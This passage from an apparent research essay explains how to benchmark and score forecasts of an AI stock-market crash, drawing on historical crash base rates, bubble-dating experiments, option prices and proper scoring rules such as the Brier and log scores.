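The US market as a whole has had too few booms to help much. Since 1792, prices have stood at double their level of three years earlier in only 65 months. Within five years, the gain had completely reversed after ten of those months, and prices had doubled again after seven. Many of the 65 months belong to the same few booms, and Goetzmann and colleagues warn that precise odds from such counts are "anecdote, not evidence".

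### Booms that run on credit

The odds of trouble also depend on who is borrowing. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It places a country in a "red zone" when three-year growth is in the top fifth of cases for business debt and the top third for share prices. It defines a second red zone in the same way for household debt and house prices.

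The chance that a financial crisis would begin was 4% in an ordinary year, 13% for a country in the business red zone and 14% for one in the household red zone. Over three years, the chance rose to 45% in the business red zone and 37% in the household red zone, compared with about 7% when neither debt nor prices were growing fast. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, so even a good warning signal could appear five years before the crisis.

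The 45% base rate should be used to judge forecasts that an AI crash will bring down banks, but not forecasts of only a fall in AI share prices. The study counts banking crises, with failing banks or panicked withdrawals, and technology shares can collapse without one. It matters for AI because companies have begun to pay for AI investment with debt as well as their own cash, according to *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026).

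### The Financial Bubble Experiment

Base rates give the odds that a boom will end in a crash, but not the date. The physicist Didier Sornette thinks the end of a bubble can be dated, and in November 2009 his group at ETH Zurich began a public test. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) set out in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* to show that they could identify bubbles before they ended and forecast the ending better than chance.

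Their theory is that buyers in a bubble imitate one another, so that growth itself speeds up, with swings that come faster and faster until the pattern breaks. For dates before the end of the bubble, their equation for the price P can be written as:

ln P = A + (T − t)^α × [B + C cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)]

Here t is the date and T is the date when the bubble ends. If B is negative and α lies between 0 and 1, the price climbs more and more steeply as T approaches, and the cosine adds the swings that get faster. A computer fits the seven unknowns (A, B, C, α, ω, φ and T) to many stretches of the price history. Each fit gives a slightly different T, and the spread of these dates is used to set two windows, a narrow one with a stated 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble and a wide one with a stated 90% chance.

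The group kept its forecast documents secret and published only a digital fingerprint of each, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Six months later it released the documents, and anyone could check them against the fingerprints. The researchers therefore could not rewrite a forecast or quietly drop the failures, and nobody could trade on the predictions in the meantime.

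| Asset | 60% window for the end | Largest fall before unsealing | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | Oct 27 – Nov 29, 2009 | 11% | Success |
| Euro-area company bonds | Oct 27, 2009 – Jan 16, 2010 | 0.7% | Bubble had ended before the forecast |
| Gold | Nov 5, 2009 – Feb 25, 2010 | 13% | Success |
| Cotton | Dec 31, 2009 – Mar 16, 2010 | 12% | Partial: a fall, but the bubble went on |

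None of the four assets entered a bear market, let alone crashed. The group was looking for "changes of regime", which included a mere slowdown in growth, and it admitted that it had not defined success in advance. It counted Brazil as a success because growth had flattened inside the wide window, although the 11% fall came about two weeks after that window closed. Cotton's fall was no larger than others in the previous year. The researchers anticipated the objection that the falls were small, and replied that great crashes come once or twice a decade, so testing forecasts of them would take longer than an academic career. That is a fair reason, but the experiment still tested forecasts of corrections rather than crashes.

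For the second round, in May 2010, Sornette and colleagues named seven bubbles and gave windows for four. They listed the measures they would use, such as the largest fall and the share of days on which prices rose, but did not say what results would count as success. For the third round, that November, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles and gave windows for 25. They later graded each forecast with a "somewhat subjective" score of −1, 0 or 1. At least 15 of the 25 windows scored 1, and three scored −1.

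At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of November 10. This one worldwide dip produced most of the 15 hits, so they amount to little more than one good call. Some of the calls were still precise. For example, the 90% window for cotton was only a week long, and the group scored it as a hit.

A fair test would place windows of the same length at random in the same price histories and count how many contain an equally large fall. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the method beat chance. AI commentators could still seal their forecasts in the same way, which takes almost no effort, as long as they also seal a definition of the crash.

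### Valuation ratios

Shiller's best-known measure of whether shares are expensive divides their price by average earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. In the late 1990s, he and the economist John Campbell compared this ratio with later changes in US share prices, using data back to the 19th century. High ratios tended to be followed by ten years of weak price growth, and were not reliably followed by the strong earnings growth that would have justified them. Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the ratio at 41 in August 2026, against a long-run average of about 17 and a high of 44 in December 1999.

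Suppose the ratio returned from 41 to 17 over ten years while real earnings grew by 2% a year. Real share prices would end at 17/41 × 1.02¹⁰, or about half, of their starting level. They could get there by losing 6.6% every year, which is too slow to count as a crash. They could also rise by half first and then lose two-thirds. The ten-year forecast would be equally right in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether or when a crash will happen.

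Shiller's own warning resembled the second case. In December 1996 he told Alan Greenspan, the chair of the Federal Reserve, that share prices were irrationally high. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, roughly doubled over the next three-plus years and then lost nearly half its value (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

The evidence is also thinner than it looks, because the data since 1871 cover only about 15 separate decades. The ratio covers the whole US market, so it does not show how expensive AI companies are. It is a good benchmark for forecasts of poor returns by 2036 but a weak one for forecasts of a crash by 2028.

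### Option prices

Option prices give a benchmark that updates every day. A put option pays its owner if a share or index falls below a set level, so its price reflects what investors will pay for protection. By combining puts, a trader can build something close to a contract that pays $100 if an index is at least 40% down in a year. If the contract costs $12, the market-implied probability is 12%, ignoring interest.

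The true probability is probably lower, because people pay extra for insurance. Investors need cash most in a crash, so they value a dollar then more than a dollar in a good year. If they value it 1.5 times as much, a price of $12 corresponds to a real probability p where 1.5p / (1.5p + 1 − p) = 0.12, so p is about 8%. The 1.5 is a guess, though, and we can't work out the right number from option prices alone.

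FX Leaders, citing an article in The Economist, gave an implied chance of about 11% that the S&P 500 would gain 30% in 2026 and 8% that it would fall severely. Those figures cover the whole index, which could fall much less than AI shares in an AI crash. Options on narrower groups of shares exist, but few people trade the ones that pay out only if there is a huge fall several years from now. An ordinary option's payout also depends on the price on its final day, so a crash followed by a quick recovery may not affect it.

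Option prices are most useful for checking a forecaster's confidence. A skeptic who gives a 50% chance of a crash when option prices imply 12% disagrees with people who have money at stake, and could have bought protection cheaply.

### What these methods say about AI shares

State Street, a financial company, produces a regular crash forecast based on the research on industry run-ups. *Measuring Market Froth* (Bhargava, Guidi and colleagues, 2022) used data from 80 countries to find which features, such as volatility and new share issues, best predict large falls. investingLive (2024) reported that in June 2024 the forecast chance of a 40% fall in the US market within two years was 18%, below its five-year average of 26%. No such fall happened in those five years, but they contain too few separate two-year periods to show that 26% was too high.

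Other researchers look for prices whose growth keeps accelerating. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) dates a bubble in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024. The shares were higher a year later, so a bubble in this statistical sense can end without a crash. The method allows only one bubble per company, so it could not have flagged Nvidia again in 2026.

The results also depend on the data. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* applies a standard test of this kind to the technology-heavy Nasdaq. The test detects the last phase of the dot-com boom but no explosive growth between 2020 and 2025, although an earlier study found some with the same procedure. A scorer shouldn't treat either result as a crash probability.

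Informal indicators looked more alarming by mid-2026. In June, the investor Ray Dalio said his bubble measures for US shares were close to their 1929 and 2000 levels, according to Fortune (2026).

Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* supports the theory in its title with a study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood of US shares that soared and then halved. Newspapers called Yahoo a bubble most often about a year before its peak, and much less as it collapsed. The study's abstract, reprinted in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), adds that crash risk was highest where analysts' forecasts were most bullish.

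However, the researchers chose only shares that had crashed for the main sample. It can therefore show how long a crash took, but not how often much-discussed bubbles avoid one. About three-quarters of the shares had halved within a year of their peak. Klement himself points to GameStop in 2021, which the press called a bubble before it burst.

### A yearly crash probability for a sector in a boom

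The industry run-ups are the best starting point for a numerical benchmark. If the yearly crash probability h is constant, the chance of two years without a crash is (1 − h)², so a two-year crash probability of P implies h = 1 − √(1 − P).

1. An ordinary US industry has a two-year probability of 14%, which makes 7% a year.
2. After a rise of 75%, the two-year probability is 36% in the US and 42% abroad, or 20% and 24% a year.
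3. After a rise of 100%, it is 53% and 50%, or 31% and 29% a year.

A reasonable estimate of the chance that a booming sector crashes, meaning that it falls at least 40% from its peak, is therefore 20 to 30% a year, with 25% as a single working number. The real uncertainty is wider. If the 40 US cases carry as much information as about 20 independent ones, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a crash within two years is 31% to 74%, or 17% to 49% a year.

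The size of the boom matters at least as much. The same formula gives a crash probability of 11% a year in the US after a 50% rise, and 55% after a 150% rise. The scorer should look up how far the chosen AI index had risen over the two years before each warning, because a skeptic who warned early in the boom was predicting a less likely event than one who repeated the warning near the top.

Changing the size of the fall makes a big difference at one end of the scale. The worst falls of the 40 US industries within two years of their run-ups give these rates:

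| Fall from the peak | Industries out of 40 | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% | 31 | 53% |
| At least 30% | 22 | 33% |
| At least 40% | 21 | 31% |
| At least 50% | 18 | 26% |

Nearly four in five booming industries entered a bear market within two years. Anyone who predicts a 20% fall after a doubling is therefore predicting the usual outcome, and a booster who rules one out will usually be wrong.

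Estimates beyond two years need more guesswork, because the data stop there. At 25% a year, the chance of a crash is 44% within two years and 76% within five. If the boom fades after two years and the rate drops back to 7% a year, the five-year chance is 55%. Either way, a skeptic who predicts that a booming sector will crash within five years is more likely than not to be right, judging by history alone.

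## Scoring the probability and the date together

When a skeptic predicts a crash within five years, the scorer needs her probability of a crash in each year to judge how much she knew.

Suppose a sector's shares go four years without a crash and then, in the fifth year, fall 40% from their peak. Every January, four forecasters put the chance of a crash in the coming year at 80%, 25%, 10% and 0%, and none of them ever changes her number. The 10% is the benchmark, a round figure between the yearly crash rates for ordinary industries in the US and abroad. After the crash, most people would remember the 80% forecaster as the one who predicted it.

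### The two main scoring rules

Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the crash happens that year and 0 if it doesn't.

- Brier score for one year: (p − y)². The scorer averages it over the years, and lower is better.
- Log score for one year: ln p if the crash happens, and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The scorer adds up the years, and closer to zero is better.

| Forecast every year | Brier, each quiet year | Brier, crash year | Average Brier | Summed log score |
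|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.52 | −6.66 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1625 | −2.54 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −2.72 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Minus infinity |

The 80% forecaster loses badly even though the crash came. She had the best score of the four in year five, but the four quiet years had each added 0.64 to her penalty, or 2.56 in total. Even a perfect score in the crash year could not have made up for that. Someone who said 50% every year would have averaged 0.25 a year, less than half her average. Her forecasts implied a chance of 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, of four quiet years in a row.

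The 25% forecaster wins under both rules because her forecast is closest to the actual frequency of one crash in five years. The 10% forecaster received almost no penalty in the quiet years but a large one in the crash year, and finished slightly behind.

The 0% forecaster got a perfect score for four years and the worst possible score in the fifth. Under the Brier rule, the worst score is 1, so her five-year average is 0.20, much better than the 80% forecaster's. Under the log rule, her score for the fifth year is ln 0, or minus infinity, and no later forecast can raise her average.

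### Why exaggerating doesn't pay

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. Suppose she believes the chance is q and states p. Her expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when p = q. If she believes 25% and says so, she expects to score 0.19, but if she says 80% to get attention, she expects to score 0.49.

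Her expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the score peaks at p = q. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives versions of both proofs for earthquakes, which, like crashes, are rare yes-or-no events.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One is the absolute gap between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance is 25% but states a probability p has an expected gap of 0.25(1 − p) + 0.75p, or 0.25 + 0.5p, so she does best by saying 0%. In the five-year example the average gaps are 0.68, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.20, and the person who called the crash impossible gets the lowest, and therefore best, score. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note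 that people still commonly use an equivalent rule, the linear score. They also warn against dividing a forecaster's Brier score by the benchmark's to get a percentage improvement, because that ratio isn't proper either. Subtracting the benchmark's score instead avoids this problem.

The weakness of a hit rate is that it depends only on whether the stated probability was on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains this for the equivalent zero–one score. The 25%, 10% and 0% forecasters each get four years out of five right, so they all have the same hit rate.

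Seismologists have also used a betting score in which forecasters stake their probabilities and split the pot. Serafini and colleagues proved that it is improper with three or more players, because a player can gain by exaggerating how far their estimate of the danger differs from the others'. In a contest between AI skeptics and boosters, this rule would encourage both sides to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

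### How many quiet years a forecaster can afford

The log score gives a simple limit on how early a forecaster can be. Take a forecaster who says p every year and a benchmark q that is lower than p. In each quiet year she loses ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) relative to the benchmark. When the crash comes she gains ln(p/q). After n quiet years and a crash, she is still ahead if:

n < ln(p/q) / ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

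For 80% against 10%, that is ln 8 / ln 4.5, or about 1.4 years. For 25% against 10%, it is ln 2.5 / ln 1.2, or about 5 years.

| Forecast every year | Quiet years she can afford against a 10% benchmark | Against a 25% benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.1 | – |
| 25% | 5.0 | – |
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The more confident a forecaster is, the fewer quiet years she can have before a crash and still beat the 10% benchmark. Someone who says 80% each year can have one quiet year but not two, and someone who says 99% has to be right in the first year. A forecaster barely above 10% can have up to nine, which is also the average number of quiet years before a crash if the true chance is 10% a year.

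The right-hand column applies to a sector in a boom, where a yearly crash probability of about 25% is normal. Even one quiet year puts the 80% forecaster behind that benchmark, and the 25% forecaster only repeats the historical rate.

The scorer has to check which period a probability covers. If a skeptic is 80% sure of a crash within five years and thinks every year is equally risky, her yearly probability is 1 − 0.2^(1/5), or about 28%. Her summed log score in the example would be −2.58, which beats the 10% benchmark. If the scorer mistook her 80% for a yearly probability, she would get a very poor score despite her good forecast.

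The Brier score has a similar limit, n < 2/(p + q) − 1. Against a 10% benchmark, it allows the 80% forecaster 1.2 quiet years and the 25% forecaster 4.7. If the crash had come after five quiet years instead of four, the 25% forecaster would have been just ahead of the benchmark on the log score and just behind it on the Brier score.

### Turning yearly probabilities into a date

People want to know whether a forecaster got the date right. With the log score, adding up the scores for each year gives the same result as scoring the date directly. If a forecaster gives a crash the probability p each year until it happens, the probability they give to a crash in year five is (1 − p)⁴ × p, because there must first be four years without one.

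| Forecast every year | Probability given to a first crash in year five | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.13% | −6.66 |
| 25% | 7.9% | −2.54 |
| 10% | 6.6% | −2.72 |
| 0% | 0 | Minus infinity |

The logarithms match the summed yearly scores because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It works just as well if the forecaster changes her number every year. If h₁ to h₅ are her yearly probabilities, then:

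ln[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)h₅] = ln(1 − h₁) + ln(1 − h₂) + ln(1 − h₃) + ln(1 − h₄) + ln h₅

The result comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines last. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) credits the result to Brown (1975).

A scorer can also convert in the other direction, from probabilities for dates to yearly probabilities. Suppose that in January 2030 someone gives a 20% chance that the crash will come in 2030, 40% for 2031, 20% for 2032 and 20% for later or never. Her yearly probability for 2030 is 20%. If 2030 passes without a crash, 80% of her forecast is left and half of that is on 2031, so her probability for 2031 is 50%. If 2031 also passes without a crash, 40% is left and half of that is on 2032, so her probability for 2032 is also 50%. If the crash then comes in 2032,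 her yearly scores add up to ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.2, which is the logarithm of the 20% she gave 2032 at the start.

Unlike the log score, the Brier score depends on how a forecast is divided into periods. A constant 25% chance of a crash each year is equivalent to a 43.75% chance over two years. If both years are quiet, the log score is −0.58 whether the scorer treats this as one two-year forecast or two yearly ones. The Brier penalty is 0.19 for the single forecast but totals 0.125 for the two yearly ones. Anyone using the Brier score therefore has to choose the length of the period beforehand and apply it to every forecaster.

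### Forecasts that are still open

A scorer has to wait for the deadline to grade a single claim such as "a crash by the end of 2030", but can already grade yearly probabilities for the years that have ended. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give the log score for an event that hasn't happened yet as the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to it not happening by now. For a constant yearly crash probability p and n years without a crash, the score is n ln(1 − p).

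At the end of year four in the example, the 0% forecaster would have led with a perfect score of 0, followed by the benchmark at −0.42, the 25% forecaster at −1.15 and the 80% forecaster at −6.44. A year later, the 0% forecaster was last and the 25% forecaster had overtaken the benchmark. Years without a crash always favor whoever gave the lowest probability, so scores for open forecasts should be labeled "provisional". But even a crash the next day could not have brought the 80% forecaster level with the benchmark.

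Grading only the crashes that have happened, and ignoring the open cases, can favor forecasters who predict crashes too soon. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) demonstrate the problem with a simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated 10,000 products that wear out and invented forecasters to predict when each one would fail. "HighInfoHannah" knew most of what determined the failure date and gave the correct odds. "PessimisticPenny" had the same information but expected failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, Penny scored 0.237 and Hannah 0.315 on a penalty score where lower is better. When Taggart and colleagues included every product and cut off the scoring at six months, Hannah scored 0.232 and Penny 0.275.

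Penny won the first comparison because it covered only early failures, and she always predicted early failures. A scorer who looks up old forecasts only after a crash gives the same advantage to people who always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) tested a cruder case, an "extremist" who added a large constant to every correct forecast. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times that of the best forecaster (2.51 against 0.64). On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better (1.16 against 1.35).

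In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) recommends grouping the record by what the forecaster said, not by what happened. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance of a crisis in each of 50 years, about five of those years should have had one.

The scoring date matters for the same reason. The proof by Jonkers and colleagues assumes that the time when scoring stops gives no information about when the event will happen. Scoring forecasts because shares have just collapsed breaks that assumption. It is safer to score every December 31, whatever the market is doing.

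### Giving credit for near misses

Some forecasters name a year. If the crash comes in year five, the log score gives minus infinity both to a forecaster who was certain of year four and to one who was certain of year fifty. That seems too harsh on the first forecaster.

The ranked probability score gives credit for being close. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes it as a generalization of the Brier score that is sensitive to distance. For each year k, the scorer takes F(k), the probability the forecaster gave to a crash by the end of that year, and O(k), which is 0 until the crash has happened and 1 afterwards. The score is the sum of the squared gaps, and lower is better:

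RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))²

A forecaster who was certain of year two has an F of 1 from that year onwards, but O stays at 0 until year five. She is wrong by a full point in years two, three and four, so she scores 3. A forecaster certain of year four would score 1.

If a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over ten years, her F rises by 0.1 a year. Her squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16 in the four years before the crash, and 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0 from year five to year ten. The total is 0.85, much better than 3, although she hardly committed to anything. If she had been certain of year five, she would have scored a perfect 0.

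The other forecasters can go on the same scale. The result depends heavily on how many years the scorer includes:

| Forecast | Score over ten years | Score over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over ten years | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 25% every year | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| 10% every year | 1.55 | 0.59 |
| Certain of year two | 3 | 3 |
| 80% every year | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 0% every year | 6 | 1 |

Scored over ten years, the 25% forecaster beats the benchmark and the 0% forecaster comes last, but over five years the 25% forecaster loses to both. She had put the chance of a crash by the end of year four at 68%, and none had happened. A five-year count also stops before the others are penalized for expecting the crash too late. When Taggart and colleagues moved their cutoff from 6 months to 12, two of their simulated forecasters similarly swapped places. One was well calibrated but less informed, and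 the other was better informed but too optimistic. The scorer should therefore set the final year of scoring before the crash happens, and well beyond the dates the forecasters are arguing about.

The 80% forecaster scores even worse than the one certain of year two, because she put most of her probability on year one. The ranked score also treats early and late errors alike. Someone certain of year two and someone certain of year eight both get a 3, although the first would have sold the shares years before the crash and the second would have held them through it.

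### How little one crash proves

The gap between two summed log scores also measures how strongly the evidence favors one set of forecasts over the other. The benchmark scored −2.72 and the 80% forecaster −6.66, a gap of 3.94. Raising e to that power gives a likelihood ratio of about 51, which means that what happened was about 51 times as likely under the benchmark's probabilities as under hers.

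The 51 to 1 ratio against her comes entirely from the quiet years. Each one was 4.5 times as likely under the benchmark (0.9 against 0.2), so after four of them the ratio stood at 410 to 1. The crash was eight times as likely under her forecast, which cut it to 51 to 1. That improved her record, but not nearly enough to vindicate her.

The 25% forecaster scored best of the four under both rules, but the whole episode, including the crash, is very little evidence of skill. What happened was only 1.2 times as likely under her numbers as under the benchmark's. A reader who had thought there was a 50% chance that her numbers were better than the benchmark's should raise that to 55%, and a reader who had started at 10% should move to 12%.

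Better timing would not have helped her much. Even a crash in the first year, her best case, would have given a ratio of only 2.5 to 1 (25% divided by 10%). The bolder 80% forecaster would have had a ratio of 8 to 1 from the same crash. This is why a single correct bold call can make a reputation, and why a bold forecaster who keeps missing falls behind so fast.

It takes many crashes to tell whether the annual chance of a crash is 25% or 10%. If it is 25%, a forecast of 25% beats the 10% benchmark's log score by an average of 0.25 × ln 2.5 + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.9), or 0.092 a year. The total gain must reach ln 20, or about 3, to give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 25%. On average that takes 32 years and eight crashes.

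Earthquake forecasters have the same problem, even with far more data. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts for 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell three times the probability of the other. The higher forecast implied 10 cells with an earthquake and the lower one about 3. Using a confidence interval around the difference in scores, they could justify preferring the higher forecast only if at least 13 cells had an earthquake, and the lower only if no more than one did. Any number in between left the comparison undecided. Scorers of crash forecasts should also be willing to call a comparison undecided, and will often have to.

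### Repeated warnings

Overlapping forecasts can make weak evidence look strong. A flood service that issues a seven-day forecast every day, like the one Taggart and colleagues studied, can have seven forecasts that cover the same flood. Columnists can make even more forecasts about a single event.

Suppose the 25% forecaster writes at the start of every month that there is a 44% chance of a crash within two years, which is equivalent to her annual forecast. The crash comes in the last month of year five. She has published 60 warnings, of which the first 36 were wrong and the last 24 were right. The benchmark for a two-year forecast is 19%. If the scorer treats the 60 warnings as independent, the likelihood ratio is about 980 to 1 in her favor. If the scorer instead counts her beliefs once per year, the ratio is 1.2 to 1.

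The simplest solution is to score each year once, using the forecaster's probability as of January 1. If she changes her mind often, the scorer can score each month once instead, using her latest probability. A probability of 25% a year becomes 1 − 0.75^(1/12), or about 2.4% a month.

When only overlapping forecasts are available, the Diebold–Mariano test is a standard way to check whether two forecasters' average scores differ by more than chance would explain. Petropoulos and colleagues note that it still works when errors in neighboring periods are related. But it needs a long record to estimate how strongly they are related, and five years with one crash isn't nearly long enough.

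### Brier or log

Forecasting sites use different scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how long the record is, so more data won't settle which rule to use.

The Brier score and the log score differ mainly in how they treat a forecaster who rules something out. The Brier score depends on the absolute size of the error, so a forecast of 0% for a rare event is never far wrong. Serafini and colleagues point out that when the true chance is below 50%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. If the true chance of a crash is 10% a year, a booster who says 0% is expected to score better than a skeptic who says 21%.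 Under the log score, the booster gets minus infinity when a crash eventually happens.

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compares forecasters who are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true chance is 10%, forecasts of 5% and 15% have the same expected Brier score. The log score favors 15% because it is closer to 50% and so expresses more doubt. Machete recommends the log score when underestimating a rare event would be harmful. His example is drought in Britain, where water companies might fail to save water. A crash is similar for anyone who may need to sell shares soon.

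The log score is the better main rule for crash forecasts, partly because yearly scores add up to a score for the date. The usual objection is that it is absurd to penalize a forecaster infinitely for one mistake, which happens when an event given zero probability occurs. Machete replies that nobody should give zero probability to something that can happen. That is a good answer when the forecaster chose the number, but with commentators the zero often comes from the scorer, who has to translate a phrase like "there is no bubble" into a probability.

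As with "inevitable", the number the scorer chooses can decide the result. In the five-year example, reading the phrase as 1% a year gives a log score of −4.65, which is better than the 80% forecaster's, while reading it as 0.1% gives −6.91, which is worse. The Brier score is 0.20 either way.

For probabilities inferred from words, the scorer should set limits in advance, such as 1% and 99%, and report the Brier score next to the log score. If a commentator beats the base rate under one rule and loses to it under the other, the result is inconclusive. The limits shouldn't apply to forecasters who published their own numbers, and anyone who wrote 0% for an event that happened should get the full penalty.

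## When being early counts as being wrong

Scoring rules measure how good a forecaster's probabilities were. They don't measure whether her warning did anyone any good, which is usually what people are arguing about when they call a forecaster "early" or "wrong". Four tests help to settle that argument:

1. Did the price later fall below its level on the day of the warning?
2. Would someone who acted on the warning have made money, after costs?
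3. Did the warning help anyone who wasn't trading, such as a regulator or an employee?
4. Did the crash come from the cause the forecaster named?

The first is the price-level test. The dot-com boom is a good case for it because a famous warning came more than three years before the peak.

### Prices after "irrational exuberance"

Greenspan (1996) asked in *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, a speech given on December 5, how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset values too high. It would be unfair to score him on this question because he wasn't making a forecast. But many people heard a warning, and the speech provides a clear date when a cautious investor might have sold.

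| Closing level | S&P 500 | Change since the speech | Nasdaq | Change since the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the speech | 744 | – | About 1,300 | – |
| Peak, March 2000 | 1,527 | +105% | 5,049 | +288% |
| Low, October 2002 | 777 | +4% | 1,114 | −14% |
| Low, March 2009 | 677 | −9% | 1,269 | −2% |

Greenspan's warning passes the price-level test on the Nasdaq in 2002. It narrowly fails on the S&P 500, which is closer to what he was talking about, even though that index had lost almost half its value. It passes there in 2009, but that was more than 12 years after the warning. The 2009 low also came from a banking crisis, so counting it would give a dot-com skeptic credit for a fall caused by bad mortgages.

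Dividends make the warning look worse. If they added about 1.6% a year, someone who held the S&P 500 from the day of the speech and reinvested them was still up about 14% at the 2002 low and 10% at the 2009 low. Nasdaq companies paid very little in dividends, so including them doesn't change the 2002 result for that index.

The price-level test is easy to apply because it needs only two prices and no opinion about what shares are worth. But it is too harsh on warnings that come years ahead, because companies usually grow in value. Suppose the S&P 500 was worth 600 in December 1996, when it traded at 744, or 24% too high, and that its value grew by 5% a year. By October 2002 it would have been worth about 800, so prices could have fallen to fair value without returning to 744. The test can also be too generous, because it uses the price on the worst day of a panic.

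### What a seller would have earned

The money test compares staying in stocks with an alternative investment. Suppose that on the day of the speech one investor kept $100 in the S&P 500, while another moved $100 from the index into US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. The bills paid roughly 4.5% a year up to 2002 and about 3.4% a year over the whole period to 2009.

| Date | Kept the shares | Sold and held bills |
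|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | $216 | $116 |
| October 2002 | $114 | $129 |
| March 2009 | $110 | $151 |

The seller was far behind at the peak and ahead at both lows. So the warning narrowly fails the price-level test in 2002. It passes the money test, but only if the seller bought back near the bottom. In 2002 and 2003 that meant buying while the index was below about 875, and the index spent only a few months there in total. Any tax on the sale would also have reduced or erased the $15 lead.

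Short sellers had a much harder time. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Someone who sold $100 of the Nasdaq short on the day of the speech would have needed $388 to close the position at the peak. If they had managed to hold on until October 2002, they would have made $14 before borrowing fees.

Options limit the loss but add a deadline. Suppose that at the end of each year from 1996 to 2001, a skeptic bought a contract that paid out if the Nasdaq was at least 40% lower a year later. He would never have collected, even though the index fell 78% from its 2000 peak to its 2002 low, because its worst calendar year in that period was 2000, when it lost 39%.

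The money test measures what most readers of a market warning care about, but its result depends on how they acted on the warning and when they bought back in, which most forecasters never mention. A scorer should choose one simple strategy beforehand, such as selling on the day of the warning and buying back after a fixed number of years, and apply it to every forecaster. Under this test, a correct warning also scores badly if it was impossible to trade on, and there are good reasons why some correct warnings are.

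### Why correct skeptics lose money

In theory, professional traders should correct wrong prices through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why they often can't. Most of these traders invest other people's money. When a mispricing gets worse before it gets better, the trader loses money, and his clients can't tell whether he was unlucky or is bad at his job. They may reasonably withdraw their money, which leaves him with the least to invest when the mispricing, and so the potential profit, is largest.

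Their model uses an underpriced asset, but the same logic applies to an overpriced one. In their numerical example, the asset is worth 1, and everyone will know this by the third period. Pessimistic investors have pushed the price down, and traders with 0.2 to invest put all of it in at a price of 0.9. Then the pessimism deepens. On top of the loss itself, clients withdraw an amount equal to 20% of it, so the traders' funds shrink to 0.1636 and the price drops to 0.7636. The withdrawals force the traders to cut their holding from 0.222 units to 0.214, selling at the lowest price one period before a certain profit.

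Traders who anticipate this hold back some cash, so the fear of being early is enough to weaken the correction. In the same example, if they put the chance of deeper pessimism at 50%, they invest only 0.174 at the start, and the first price, 0.874, is further from the true value.

Shleifer and Vishny consider the objections that clients may be slow to leave, that funds can forbid withdrawals for a few years, and that outsiders could supply fresh money. They reply that lenders often demand repayment immediately, and that outsiders seldom know enough about a specialized market to step in. Clients also dislike being locked in with a manager who may be incompetent. In 1993, US funds that investors could leave at will held $617 billion of American shares, compared with $20 billion in funds that never had to pay investors out. Their argument is strongest for large mispricings, when most specialists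 have already invested all they can.

Until the crash comes, a skeptic who is early has the same record as one who is wrong. This makes it hard for a scorer to judge an open forecast and for a client to decide whether to leave. Michael Burry's investors, for example, tried to pull out before his bet against sub-prime mortgages paid off.

### Why prices need not correct at once

Even traders with plenty of money may choose not to bet against a bubble. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, show how this could work when every professional knows that prices are too high:

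1. Shares rise faster than cash earns interest, at first for good reasons. At some unknown date the good reasons stop, but enthusiastic amateurs keep the price rising at the same speed.
2. The professionals notice one after another. None of them knows whether she is among the first to notice or the last.
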